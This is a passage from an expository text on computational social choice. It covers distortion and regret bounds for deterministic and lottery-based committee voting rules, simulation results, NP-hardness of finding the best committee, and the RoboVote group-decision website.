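For larger committees, Caragiannis and colleagues use 3k second-place alternatives in the same way, and the other m − 3k alternatives share the first places. They arrange the ballots so that voters with the same first choice have at most two different second choices. If the rule chooses t first-place alternatives, the voters who rank those first have at most 2t different second choices. The rule may also choose k − t second-place alternatives. Setting both groups aside removes at most k + t ≤ 2k of the 3k second-place alternatives, so at least k remain to form a rival committee. A third of the voters rank a member of the rival committee second, and their first choices are not on the chosen committee. The distortion is therefore at least 1 + m(m − 3k)/(6k).

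An even simpler profile gives a lower bound for committees that are large relative to m. If every alternative is the first choice of n/m voters, then for any committee of up to half the alternatives, there is another of the same size that has equally many first choices and shares no members with it. The distortion is then at least 1 + m. If k is more than m/2, the best other committee includes all m − k alternatives left out of the chosen one, and the distortion is at least 1 + m(m − k)/k, which equals the upper bound. Across all committee sizes, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most 8.

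The table gives the bounds for 100 alternatives. The rule based on plurality scores guarantees the upper bound, and no deterministic rule can guarantee less than the lower bound. The last column gives the best possible guarantee for regret.

| Places on the committee | Upper bound on distortion | Lower bound on distortion | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,901 | 2,451 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1,901 | 284 | 0.5 |
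| 10 | 901 | 118 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 101 | 101 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 0.1 |

Even a committee of 50 out of 100 alternatives can miss almost all the available utility. If the 50 missing alternatives are the favorites of half the voters, each of those voters may value only their favorite, while the other voters may be indifferent among all 100. The committee is then worth 0.01 to each indifferent voter and nothing to the rest.

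The upper bound uses only first choices. Borodin, Halpern and colleagues point out in *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* that a deterministic rule with complete rankings can't improve on it by more than a constant factor. The lower positions in a ranking still affect the regret, and therefore the distortion, of each committee on a particular profile, but on the least favorable profiles they don't help enough to change how the guarantee grows with m.

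The distortion is still of order m² if voters calculate their plurality vote from their exact utilities by a fixed method, as Caragiannis and Procaccia allowed, instead of naming their favorite. A voter who values two alternatives at 1/2 each must still vote for only one, and under any such method some alternative a loses at least half of its ties. If nearly every voter values a and one of the alternatives that beat it at 1/2 each, a gets no votes although it is worth 1/2 to almost everyone. The votes are spread over so many alternatives that one with hardly any value can win. Information about the strength of preferences can help more. Latifian and colleagues show that asking voters which alternatives exceed a single utility threshold reduces the order to m.

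### Regret never exceeds one half

The same rule based on plurality scores also gives the best possible guarantee for regret. Let P again be the number of voters whose first choice is on the committee. For a given rival, let Q be the number whose first choice is on the rival but not on the committee. These Q voters each add 1 to the rival's advantage. The remaining n − P − Q voters have their first choice on neither committee, so the rival's best member is in second place or lower, and each of them adds at most 1/2. The total is at most

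Q + (n − P − Q)/2 = (n + Q − P)/2.

The chosen committee has the highest possible plurality score, so Q can't exceed P. The total is therefore at most n/2, and the regret at most 1/2. When k is more than m/2, fewer alternatives are left out than chosen, and none of them has more first places than a chosen one. P is then at least n × k/m and Q is at most n × (m − k)/m, which lowers the bound on the regret to 1 − k/m.

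No deterministic rule can improve on these figures. For k up to m/2, suppose 2k alternatives split the first-place votes equally. Any committee of k then leaves out the favorites of at least half the voters. If those voters care only about their favorites and the others are indifferent, the regret is at least 1/2. When k is larger, the same argument with all m alternatives gives a lower bound of 1 − k/m.

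Since the largest possible loss is 1 per voter, a regret of 1/2 is still a weak guarantee. It also doesn't improve as the committee grows from one member to half the alternatives, because the rival committee grows too. But the worst profile for k members occurs only when voters have at least 2k different favorites. Eight people choosing four restaurants could have that many. If they choose eight or more, the list can include everyone's favorite, so nobody loses anything.

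### What a distortion of 9,901 means for a user

A plurality winner can be thousands of times worse than the best alternative, as the bound of 9,901 allows, only if first choices are spread evenly over 100 alternatives, the winner's few supporters are indifferent, and nearly everyone else cares about a single rival. The proof gives a better bound once we know how many first places the committee has. If a single winner among 100 alternatives has 40% of first places, its distortion is at most 1 + 100 × (1/0.4 − 1) = 151. If five alternatives together have 80%, their distortion is at most 26.

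These numbers are still large, and they fall only slowly as voters agree more. An alternative that 90% of voters rank first could have a distortion of up to 12.1, because those voters might barely care and the ballots don't show how much they do. Its regret is at most 0.1. Regret is probably the more useful number for a group that wants to know how much it might lose.

RoboVote, a free website for group decisions that some of the paper's authors helped design, reports a guarantee of this kind. It once displayed a message that the winning set was "guaranteed to maximize the total value up to an error of 0.2". The scale sets the total value that all voters place on all alternatives to 1, so the error is the regret on that group's own ballots. The committee {a, c} in the ten-voter example would have the same guarantee. Actual losses may be much smaller, as average regret was generally below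 0.1 in the experiments of Caragiannis and colleagues.

Formulas for how distortion grows with m are also a poor guide when there are few alternatives. With four alternatives and two places, the upper bound is only 5, and the best committee in the example has a distortion of 2. Ebadian and colleagues note that elections for political leaders and the final stage of academic hiring often involve few options. They calculated the exact worst cases for a family of lottery rules with up to five alternatives, and found them significantly better than the general bounds. The exact figures also led to different recommendations about which rule to use.

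Worst-case distortion is most questionable as a way of ranking voting rules. By this standard, plurality is about as good as a deterministic rule can be, while Borda and *Copeland's rule*, which chooses the alternative that wins the most pairwise contests, have unbounded distortion. Borda and Copeland would both choose d in the ten-voter example. Yet plurality ignores almost the whole ballot, and a new alternative can change the winner by drawing first places away from a similar one. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, say that counterintuitive results like this ranking have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems.

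The result depends on the assumption that rankings follow utilities without error. For d to be worthless, all ten voters must place it second even though they value it no more than the alternatives below it. Alipour and Goyal assume instead that rankings contain random errors, which are more likely when two utilities are close. A worthless alternative would then vary in position rather than always come second. Under their model, Borda and Copeland have guarantees that don't get worse as the number of alternatives grows, and plurality does worse than both. The original proof still holds under its own assumption, but the recommendation for plurality is much less secure.

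Plurality's advantage also depends on how the model limits utilities. In the *metric* model, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and a voter's disutility from an alternative is the distance between them. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) gives 3 as the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can achieve in that model and 2m − 1 as plurality's distortion, which is 199 for 100 alternatives. But under unit-sum utilities, the distortion of the rules that achieve 3 grows with the number of voters. A group that doesn't know which model describes its members better can't simply choose the rule with the smallest worst case.

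Another response is to average over utilities instead of assuming the worst ones. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) assumes that utilities come from a probability distribution. For each profile, it divides the expected welfare of the best alternative by the expected welfare of the winner, and it takes the largest ratio over all profiles. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) also averages over the profiles, and notes that Gonczarowski and colleagues' measure always lies between this average and the ordinary worst case. Such averages depend on the distribution, which the designer may not know, so Gonczarowski and colleagues designed a rule, binomial voting, whose guarantees don't depend on it.

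## How much does choosing by lottery help?

A deterministic rule picks one outcome, which may be nearly worthless, but a lottery can give every alternative some chance of being chosen. If the lottery selects the best alternative with probability p, its expected social welfare is at least p times the maximum, so its distortion is at most 1/p.

The *uniform lottery* ignores the ballots and gives each of the m alternatives probability 1/m, so its distortion is at most m. With 100 alternatives, its distortion is at most 100, while every deterministic rule has a distortion of at least 2,451 on some profile. The uniform lottery's bound holds even without the unit-sum assumption. Boutilier and colleagues show that without this assumption, no lottery can guarantee a distortion of lower order than m, so the rankings barely help unless the assumption holds, in which case they help a good deal.

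In the earlier example with eleven voters, the best deterministic choice was a, with a distortion of 3.4. The uniform lottery has an expected social welfare of 11/3, because each voter's utilities average 1/3. The social welfare of a is at most 5 + 2/2 + 4/3 = 22/3, and the maximums for b and c are slightly lower. The uniform lottery's distortion is therefore (22/3)/(11/3) = 2, and a lottery tailored to the ballots has an even lower distortion.

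| Lottery | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 |
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2 |
| Best for these ballots | 44% | 35% | 21% | 1.76 |

Boutilier and colleagues found an efficient way to compute the best lottery for any profile. For a fixed lottery, finding the worst utilities is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Searching for the lottery at the same time would mean multiplying unknown probabilities by unknown utilities, which is not linear. They avoid this by replacing the search for the worst utilities with its *dual*, an equivalent linear program in which the probabilities appear only in linear terms.

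### One winner: the limit of order √m

Even the best lottery can't guarantee a small distortion when there are many alternatives. Suppose there are 100 alternatives and n voters form ten equal groups, each with a different favorite. Any lottery gives at least one of these ten favorites, say x, a probability of at most 10%. In the worst case, the supporters of x care only about x and everyone else values all 100 alternatives equally. Then x has a social welfare of 0.1n + 0.9n/100 = 0.109n, and every other alternative has 0.009n. The lottery's expected social welfare is at most 0.1 × 0.109n + 0.9 × 0.009n = 0.019n, so the distortion is at least 5.7. Boutilier and colleagues use the same argument with √m groups to show a lower bound of √m/3 for any number of alternatives m.

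They come close to this limit with a rule based on *harmonic scores*. An alternative earns 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. A voter's utility for the alternative in position r is at most 1/r, so an alternative's harmonic score is the greatest social welfare it could have. All the scores add up to n × H_m, where H_m = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m grows about as fast as the logarithm of m. For 100 alternatives, H_m is about 5.19.

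The rule tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws an alternative uniformly. On tails, it draws one with probability proportional to its harmonic score. For 100 alternatives, the guarantee follows from comparing the best alternative's social welfare with 0.228n:

- If the best alternative is worth more than 0.228n, its harmonic score is also more than 0.228n, out of a total of 5.19n. The rule then selects it with probability at least 1/2 × 0.228/5.19, or about 2.2%, so the distortion is at most about 45.6.
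- If it is worth 0.228n or less, the uniform draw is good enough. That draw has an expected social welfare of 0.01n and happens half the time, so the ratio is at most 0.228/0.005, which is again about 45.6.

The threshold of 0.228 is √(H_m/m), chosen to make the two bounds equal. For any m, this gives a distortion of at most 2√(m × H_m), which exceeds order √m only by a factor of order √(log m). Boutilier and colleagues reduced this factor with a much more complicated rule. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) eliminated it by using lotteries over representative committees.

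The harmonic rule is still attractive because it is *strategyproof*, which means that no voter can raise her expected utility by submitting a false ranking. On tails, the rule is equivalent to drawing one voter at random and choosing the alternative in position r of her ballot with probability proportional to 1/r. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and higher positions then have better chances, so she does best by ranking the alternatives in the order she values them. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues report that no strategyproof rule can have a distortion of lower order than √(m log m), which the harmonic rule achieves.

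Giving some weight to lower positions is essential. *Random dictatorship*, which always takes the drawn voter's first choice, is also strategyproof. But *Explainable and Efficient Randomized Voting Rules*, by Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, shows that its distortion is of order m√m, so in the worst case it does worse than ignoring the ballots.

### From one winner to a committee

Suppose the group chooses a committee of k of the m alternatives, and each voter's utility is her utility for her favorite member. If the group draws the committee uniformly at random, each alternative is on it with probability k/m. This holds for each voter's favorite member of the best committee, so her expected utility is at least k/m times her utility from the best committee. The expected social welfare is therefore at least k/m times the maximum, and the distortion is at most m/k.

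Caragiannis and colleagues extend the harmonic rule by giving each alternative a the inclusion probability

p_a = 1/2 × k/m + 1/2 × k × har(a)/(n × H_m),

where har(a) is its harmonic score. These probabilities add up to k, the number of places. To turn them into a lottery over committees, no p_a may exceed 1, and the committee must always have exactly k members. Caragiannis and colleagues use an extension of the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem to show that a suitable lottery exists whenever the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k.

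A simple way to carry out such a lottery is to divide a line of length k into one segment per alternative, where alternative a's segment has length p_a, and then pick a random number u between 0 and 1. The lottery selects the alternatives whose segments contain the points u, u + 1, …, u + k − 1. Since the points are 1 apart and no segment is longer than 1, no alternative is selected twice.

In the earlier example where ten voters choose two of four alternatives, the calculation gives:

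| Alternative | Harmonic score | Inclusion probability | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5.83 | 0.530 | 0 to 0.530 |
| b | 4.33 | 0.458 | 0.530 to 0.988 |
| c | 5.67 | 0.522 | 0.988 to 1.510 |
| d | 5.00 | 0.490 | 1.510 to 2 |

If u is below 0.51, the two points fall in the segments of a and c. If u is between 0.53 and 0.988, they fall in the segments of b and d. The lottery therefore selects {a, c} 51% of the time and {b, d} almost 46% of the time, with small chances of {a, d} and {c, d}. Reordering the segments would produce different committees but the same inclusion probabilities, and the guarantee below depends only on those probabilities.

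### Why the harmonic rule guarantees 2√(m × H_m)

The proof for committees compares the social welfare of the best committee, W, with the same threshold, n√(H_m/m).

Suppose first that W is at most n√(H_m/m). A voter's utility for a committee is at least the average of her utilities for its k members. Each alternative is a member with probability at least k/(2m), and her utilities for all alternatives add up to 1, so the expected sum of her utilities for the members is at least k/(2m) and their expected average is at least 1/(2m). The expected social welfare over all n voters is therefore at least n/(2m), and the ratio of W to the expected social welfare is at most 2m√(H_m/m) = 2√(m × H_m).

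Now suppose that W is larger than n√(H_m/m). Assign each voter to her favorite member of the best committee, and let T_a be the total utility that the voters assigned to a have for a. These totals add up to W. Whenever the lottery includes a, the voters assigned to a receive at least T_a, so the expected social welfare is at least the sum of p_a × T_a. The harmonic score of a is at least T_a, which means that p_a is at least k × T_a/(2n × H_m). The expected social welfare is therefore at least

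k/(2n × H_m) × the sum of T_a² over the k members of the best committee.

For a given total, a sum of k squares is smallest when all the terms are equal, so this sum is at least W²/k. The k cancels, and the expected social welfare is at least W²/(2n × H_m). The distortion is therefore at most 2n × H_m/W, which is less than 2√(m × H_m) because W is above the threshold.

This guarantee doesn't improve with more places on the committee because two effects cancel. Each alternative is k times as likely to be on the committee as it would be to win alone, but the best committee's welfare may be divided among k members, each with a lower harmonic score.

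The proof works as long as no p_a exceeds 1. The highest possible p_a belongs to an alternative that everyone ranks first, and with 100 alternatives this value stays below 1 for committees of up to nine. For larger committees, Caragiannis and colleagues give more weight to the uniform part, which weakens the bound. But the uniform bound m/k is lower than the harmonic bound for committees of three or more.

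| Places, out of 100 alternatives | Harmonic rule, at most | Uniform lottery, at most | Any lottery, at least | Any deterministic rule, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6 | 100 | 5.8 | 2,451 |
| 2 | 45.6 | 50 | 5.8 | 784 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 20 | 5.8 | 284 |
| 9 | 45.6 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 136 |
| 20 | – | 5 | 4.3 | 101 |
| 50 | – | 2 | 2.0 | 101 |

With 50 places, a uniformly drawn committee is worth at least half the maximum in expectation, while any deterministic rule can choose a committee worth about a hundredth of the maximum. It is uncomfortable that a rule that ignores the ballots has the best guarantee for most of these sizes. But the guarantee measures only performance on the worst profile, and on many others the ballots indicate a much better committee.

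### Why extra places don't help at first

Extra places improve both the chosen committee and the best committee it is compared with, as they do for regret under deterministic rules. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the lower bound stays on the order of √m until k reaches about √m.

For 100 alternatives and k places, divide the voters into 11k equal groups with different favorites. The inclusion probabilities of these favorites add up to at most k, so the k least likely ones have an average probability of at most 1/11. Suppose their supporters, who make up 1/11 of the voters, care only about their favorites, and the rest are indifferent. A committee of these k favorites is worth

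n × (1/11 + 10/11 × 1/100) = 0.1n.

The lottery satisfies the supporters at most 1/11 of the time, so its expected social welfare is at most

n × (1/11 × 1/11 + 10/11 × 1/100) ≈ 0.0174n.

The ratio is about 5.8 whatever k is, but the construction needs 11k different favorites, so it works only for up to nine places. With more places, there are too few alternatives, and the lower bound starts to fall.

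These results left a gap between the upper and lower bounds, which is widest when k is about the cube root of m. There the uniform lottery guarantees a distortion of about m^(2/3) and the lower bound is about m^(1/2), so they differ by a factor of order m^(1/6). Borodin and colleagues closed the gap in 2022 by showing that the best possible distortion with full rankings is of order √m or m/k, whichever is smaller. Their rule combines a uniform committee with one drawn from a lottery over larger representative committees, and its distortion is at most 4√m when k is at most √m.

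Borodin and colleagues also found the weak step in the earlier rule. When the harmonic formula would give a popular alternative an inclusion probability above 1, Caragiannis and colleagues shift weight to the uniform part, which lowers the chances of all the well-ranked alternatives. Borodin and colleagues instead cap that alternative's probability at 1 and leave the other probabilities unchanged. This change alone reduces the gap to a logarithmic factor.

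For 100 alternatives, the improvement is small. The new bound of 40 beats the harmonic rule's 45.6 when there are one or two places, but from three places on, the uniform lottery has a lower, and therefore better, bound than either. The idea of mixing has lasted better than the particular bounds. Latifian and colleagues also combine an informed choice with a uniformly random committee when ballots reveal some strength of preference.

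### Lotteries reduce regret much less

Lotteries lower the best possible distortion for one winner from order m² to order √m, but they can't reduce worst-case regret below 1/4 for committees of size k, where k is at most half the number of alternatives. The proof uses the same profile as for deterministic rules, in which 2k alternatives split the first places equally. The k of these least likely to be chosen have an average inclusion probability of at most 1/2. Suppose their supporters, who are half of all voters, care only about their favorites. On average, these supporters miss out at least half the time, so the average loss over all voters is at least 1/4.

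Caragiannis and colleagues guarantee a regret of at most 1/2 × (1 − k²/m²) with a rule based on plurality scores, which count how many voters rank each alternative first. The rule considers only the alternatives with the highest scores and leaves each of them out with a probability inversely proportional to its score. The expected number of voters who lose their first choice is therefore the same for each of these alternatives, so no other committee has an advantage from the absence of one popular alternative.

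| Places, out of 100 alternatives | Best deterministic guarantee | Guarantee by lottery | No lottery can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49995 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.09 |

Lotteries reduce distortion in large part by avoiding almost worthless outcomes, rather than by coming close to the best one. This greatly improves the distortion ratio but hardly changes the loss per voter.

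### When is a lottery acceptable?

All these guarantees apply to the average over many draws, so a single draw can be bad. In the ten-voter example, the harmonic rule selects {b, d}, the committee with the highest distortion of the six, almost half the time. With 100 alternatives and one winner, even if every voter ranked the same alternative first, the rule would select it only about 10% of the time, which few groups would accept. Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues observe in *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) that voters can feel uneasy about a rule that gives every candidate a chance, including those widely considered unacceptable.

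Computing the best lottery for each profile avoids these failures. It always selects a unanimous favorite, and if every voter ranks one alternative below another, it never needs to give the lower one any chance of winning. But its probabilities come from a large optimization problem, so they are hard to explain. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues argue that voting could lose its main advantage over opaque AI systems if people can't follow the procedure, and they study rules that add one simple random step to a familiar way of counting votes.

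Drawing the winner from a short published list, with equal chances, would be easy to explain. In the metric model, where disutility is distance, Cai and colleagues show that a list of fixed length is enough for a distortion below 3, which is the best a deterministic rule can achieve. With unit-sum utilities, Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that drawing from a list of k different alternatives has a distortion of at least order m²/k², so a short list is hardly better than a single deterministic choice. The value of this compromise therefore depends heavily on which model of utility is right.

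A lottery's expected welfare matters more when a group decides often. A team that picks a restaurant by lottery every week will get close to that average over a year. Ebadian, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues consider lotteries well suited to frequent decisions with low stakes, and generally unpalatable for rare ones with high stakes. Some serious decisions are still made by lottery, such as choosing jurors or the members of citizens' assemblies.

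A group can sometimes avoid a draw by treating the probabilities as shares of time or money. The eleven voters could divide a budget among a, b and c in the proportions 44, 35 and 21, and the distortion of 1.76 would apply to the division. Cai and colleagues mention the two consuls of ancient Rome, who led in alternate months. Dividing money this way works only if half the money is worth about half as much to a voter, which is plausible for a grant program but not for a bridge.

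Lotteries also have advantages that don't depend on distortion. If one of two voters prefers a and the other prefers b, no fixed choice treats both voters and both alternatives equally. Brandt notes in *Rolling the Dice* (2017) that such cases call for chance or some other tie-breaker. A lottery can also give a minority some influence where a majority would otherwise win every time. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues point out that this can raise total utility, since a large group whose favorites have little chance may care intensely while everyone else is indifferent.

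The essay *There are no deterministic voting systems* (2020) responds to the dislike of chance by arguing that every voting system is partly random, and that systems differ in how sharply the probability of an outcome changes as support changes. This is a fair point about close votes, where a few absences can decide the result. It is less persuasive about landslides, because a lottery can overturn one when a few absences can't.

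Caragiannis and colleagues consider lotteries especially practical when the group samples from the same lottery repeatedly, when the voters are well informed, or when they are indifferent to the outcome, as software agents may be. The researchers chose a deterministic rule for their website, RoboVote, because its users, such as friends choosing a film, don't meet these conditions.

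## Which rule does best on ordinary votes, and can it be computed?

Friends choosing a film rarely submit the worst possible ballots, so a worst-case guarantee is a poor guide to how well a rule usually works. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore ran simulations to compare nine established voting rules with their own two deterministic rules, one of which minimizes regret on each profile and the other distortion.

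### Eleven rules in small elections

Every simulated election had 8 voters and 10 alternatives, because the researchers expected RoboVote's users to vote in small groups. The rules chose between one and four winners, with best-representative utility for sets. The established rules included plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland. The other five were:

- *approval voting*, in which each voter supports as many alternatives as she likes
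- *single transferable vote* (STV), which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and passes its ballots on to their next choices
- Kemeny's rule, which finds the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots
- Bucklin's rule, which counts lower and lower places until some alternative has a majority
- Tideman's rule, which works from pairwise votes.

The votes came from random numbers and from real data.

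| Data | Rankings | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random | follow from the utilities | uniformly random, adding up to 1 |
| Jester | follow from the ratings | ratings of 150 jokes by over 50,000 people |
| Sushi | 5,000 people ranked 100 kinds of sushi | random, but consistent with the rankings |
| T-shirts | 30 people ranked 11 designs | random, but consistent with the rankings |

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. They measured each rule's loss under the simulated utilities, rather than under the worst utilities that fit the ballots. Average regret was generally below 0.1, compared with a worst case of 0.5. The charts of average distortion go up to only 1.25, while the general upper bound for choosing one of ten alternatives is 91.

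These losses are small partly because even a random choice would lose little. With uniformly random utilities, an average alternative is worth 0.1 per voter and the best of the ten only about 0.16, so a winner picked at random would have an average regret of about 0.06. The comparison between rules is therefore more informative than the size of the losses.

The regret-minimizing rule beat all nine established rules in every setting except choosing a single joke from the Jester data. Borda did well at choosing a single winner but not larger sets, while plurality and STV showed the opposite pattern.

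The earlier example with ten voters and four alternatives suggests why. Borda's two highest scorers are d and a, and plurality's are a and c. If utilities are uniformly random, a voter's four choices are worth on average 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06 to her, from first to last, so {a, d} has an expected social welfare of 3.7 and {a, c} has 4.5. Alternative d scores well under Borda because everyone ranks it second, but a second winner helps more if it is the favorite of voters whom the first winner leaves out. This advantage depends on best-representative utility, and Borda's broadly liked alternatives would do better if every member of the set counted fully.

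### Why minimizing distortion led to higher distortion

The regret-minimizing rule also beat the distortion-minimizing rule in every experiment, even when the researchers judged the rules by average distortion. This result surprised them, and they did not explain it.

The earlier example of ten friends and eleven films shows one likely cause. The distortion-minimizing rule picks one friend's favorite over the film that everyone ranks second, because the second choice could be worthless. That case is unlikely. With uniformly random utilities, a first choice is worth 0.27 on average, a second choice 0.18 and each lower choice about 0.06. The expected social welfare is then 1.8 for the shared second choice, but only 0.27 + 9 × 0.06 ≈ 0.8 for a friend's favorite, so the rule loses more than half of the expected welfare.

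Worst cases also require the winner's opponents to have stronger preferences than its supporters. Suppose 60 voters prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a. Each voter's utilities for the two alternatives sum to 1, and her utility for the one she prefers is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. The expected social welfare of a is 60 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.25 = 55, and that of b is 45. In the worst case for a, its supporters are indifferent and its opponents care only about b, so a has 30 and b has 70. This can't happen by chance in a large group if the strength of a voter's preference is unrelated to which alternative she prefers. It can happen if a is a new road that saves 60 residents a minute each and ruins the homes of the other 40. Averaging over random utilities misses this danger, although the worst case exaggerates it.

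### The best average rule depends on the utilities

If the designer knows how utilities are distributed, she can calculate the average utility of the alternative in each position on a ballot. Boutilier and colleagues proved that, when all utilities are independent draws from the same distribution, the rule that maximizes expected welfare awards these averages as points for each position. The same reasoning works for uniformly random unit-sum utilities. The table shows the points for ten alternatives, scaled so that a first place earns 100.

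| How utilities arise | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random, adding up to 1 | 100 | 66 | 49 | 29 | 3 |
| Independent, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 100 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 10 |
| Independent, 0 or 1 with equal chances | 100 | 99 | 95 | 62 | 0.1 |

The first row describes the random utilities in the 2017 experiments. When choosing one winner under this distribution, no rule could have a lower average regret than the rule with these points. The regret-minimizing rule's success therefore shows only that it beat nine rules that weren't designed for this distribution. The points in the second row are equally spaced, so they always select the same winner as Borda.

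The third row is binomial voting, which Gonczarowski and colleagues designed for an unknown distribution. An alternative in position r earns points proportional to the chance of getting at least r heads in m coin tosses. They proved that if utilities are independent draws from any distribution between 0 and 1 with median ν, binomial voting achieves at least ν/2 of the best possible expected welfare. For a median of 0.5, that is only a quarter, but the guarantee requires knowing nothing about the distribution except its range. With two alternatives, simple majority is optimal for every such distribution.

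Gonczarowski and colleagues average over utilities but not over profiles because ballots become public after an election but utilities never do. A journalist could use the ballots to point out that the winner probably has low welfare. Lotteries lose their advantage in this setting because a lottery's expected welfare is a weighted average of its outcomes' expected welfare, so it can't exceed that of the best outcome.

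Distortion can be high even on average. *Beyond the worst case* considers n voters who value each of m alternatives at 1 with probability 1/(nm) and at 0 otherwise. On average, only one of the nm utilities is then positive. A voter who values one alternative at 1 ranks it first, but the others rank at random, so her vote can't be picked out. With enough voters, every rule has an average distortion of order m, so even the best rule is hardly better than a random pick. If utilities are instead uniform between two nonnegative numbers, a random pick has an average distortion of at most 2, because its expected utility per voter is the midpoint of the range, which is at least half the maximum.

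Alipour and Goyal use another kind of average, over random ballots, and keep the worst case over utilities. Each voter builds her ranking from the top, and alternatives with higher utility are more likely to come next. A parameter β measures how closely the rankings follow the utilities. Selecting the first choice of a randomly drawn voter then has a distortion of at most m × e^β, because each voter ranks the best alternative first with probability at least 1/(m × e^β).

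This bound grows quickly with β, but the distortion can be close to m even when rankings follow utilities almost perfectly. This happens when voters have many different favorites and everyone likes one compromise almost as much as their favorite. The compromise then has by far the highest welfare, but hardly any voters rank it first.

### Exact answers for one winner

The table below gives some of the exact worst cases that Ebadian and colleagues calculated for up to five alternatives. A *scoring rule* gives each alternative points for its position on each ballot. The deterministic version picks the alternative with the most points, while the lottery version picks each alternative with probability proportional to its points.

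| Worst-case distortion | 2 alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic scoring rule found | 3 | 5.5 | 8.33 | 11.42 |
| Random voter's first choice | 1.52 | 2.16 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmonic lottery with a uniform draw half the time | 1.71 | 2.28 | 2.75 | 3.17 |
| Harmonic lottery alone | 1.56 | 1.99 | 2.35 | 2.68 |
| Best scoring lottery | 1.5 | 1.87 | 2.19 | 2.47 |
| No lottery can guarantee less than | 1.5 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 2.30 |

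Adding the uniform draw gives the harmonic lottery its good guarantee when there are many alternatives, but it makes the guarantee worse when there are five or fewer. By this measure, the simpler lottery without the uniform draw is better for a short list of finalists.

Ebadian and colleagues also found a faster way to compute the best lottery for a given profile. They need to consider only the utilities in which a voter values her top r alternatives at 1/r each. They also replace each unknown probability p_a with d × p_a, where d is the unknown distortion. The probabilities sum to 1, so the new variables sum to d, and the program can minimize the distortion by minimizing that sum, without multiplying two unknowns. The number of variables and constraints falls from order n × m² to order n × m. With 1,000 voters and 60 alternatives, the new program took less than 150 seconds on every simulated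 profile, while the older one finished within three hours on only one type of profile.

### Why the best committee is hard to find

A deterministic rule that chooses one winner can minimize regret or distortion just by comparing each alternative with every other. For committees, the number of comparisons grows much faster. Fifty alternatives form 19,600 committees of three, so comparing each committee with every other takes about 384 million comparisons.

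Caragiannis and colleagues proved that finding the best committee is *NP-hard* for both measures. This means that a method that is fast on every instance would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many scheduling and routing problems for which none is known.

Their proof uses *dominating sets*. In a town where three streets meet at every crossing and each street joins two crossings, a set of crossings is dominating if every crossing outside it is one street away from a crossing in it. Finding the smallest dominating set is known to be NP-hard.

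The proof turns each crossing into an alternative and each street into a group of 2c voters, where c is a large number. These voters rank the two ends of their street second and third, with c voters choosing each order. Each voter's first choice is a filler alternative that barely affects the result. Three streets meet at each crossing, so each crossing gets 3c second places and 3c third places.

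A crossing that is not on the committee can add up to 3c/2 + 3c/3 = 2.5c to a rival's advantage if none of its neighbors is on the committee either. If a neighbor is on the committee, the c voters who rank that neighbor second and the crossing third no longer count, so the crossing can add at most 3c/2 + 2c/3, or about 2.17c.

The ballots also include extra alternatives that can each add about 2.3c or more. To minimize regret, the committee must therefore have a member on or next to every crossing. It should cover the crossings with as few members as possible, to leave room for the extra alternatives that would help a rival most. The best committee thus contains a smallest dominating set, so a fast way to find the best committee would also solve the problem of the crossings.

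### Six ways to compute it

NP-hardness doesn't rule out solving small elections. The researchers compared six methods for finding the regret-minimizing committee:

- *Direct comparison* checks every committee against every rival.
- *Submodular maximization* looks for the strongest rival to each committee, using the fact that extra members add less and less to its advantage.
- *Many integer programs* find the strongest rival to each committee by solving a separate optimization problem with whole-number variables.
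- *A single integer program* selects the committee with the smallest regret directly, but needs an additional constraint for each possible committee.

The other two methods add a shortcut to submodular maximization and to the many integer programs. For each committee, the computer first builds a rival by repeatedly adding the member that helps most. This rival has at least 63% of the strongest rival's advantage. If the committee's regret against this rival exceeds the regret of the best committee found so far, the computer can discard the committee without further work.

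The researchers tested the methods on 10,000 instances with 15 voters, three winners and between 10 and 50 alternatives. They set a two-minute limit because a website needs to deliver results quickly. The shortcut helped, but the single integer program was much faster than the other methods and solved instances with 50 alternatives in less than 10 seconds.

It is fast only when choosing a few winners. Choosing ten winners from 50 alternatives would require more than 10 billion additional constraints. For larger committees, one could use plurality scores instead. They are easy to count and have the same worst-case regret guarantee over all profiles, but they may not select the best committee for a particular profile.

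### RoboVote

The researchers implemented the single integer program on RoboVote, which launched on November 7, 2016. *RoboVote Helps Groups Make Decisions Using AI-Driven Methods* (Spice, 2016) described the site as a project of researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. Ariel Procaccia, one of its creators, said that voting rules for political elections are hard to change, but a website can use whichever rules its designers think best.

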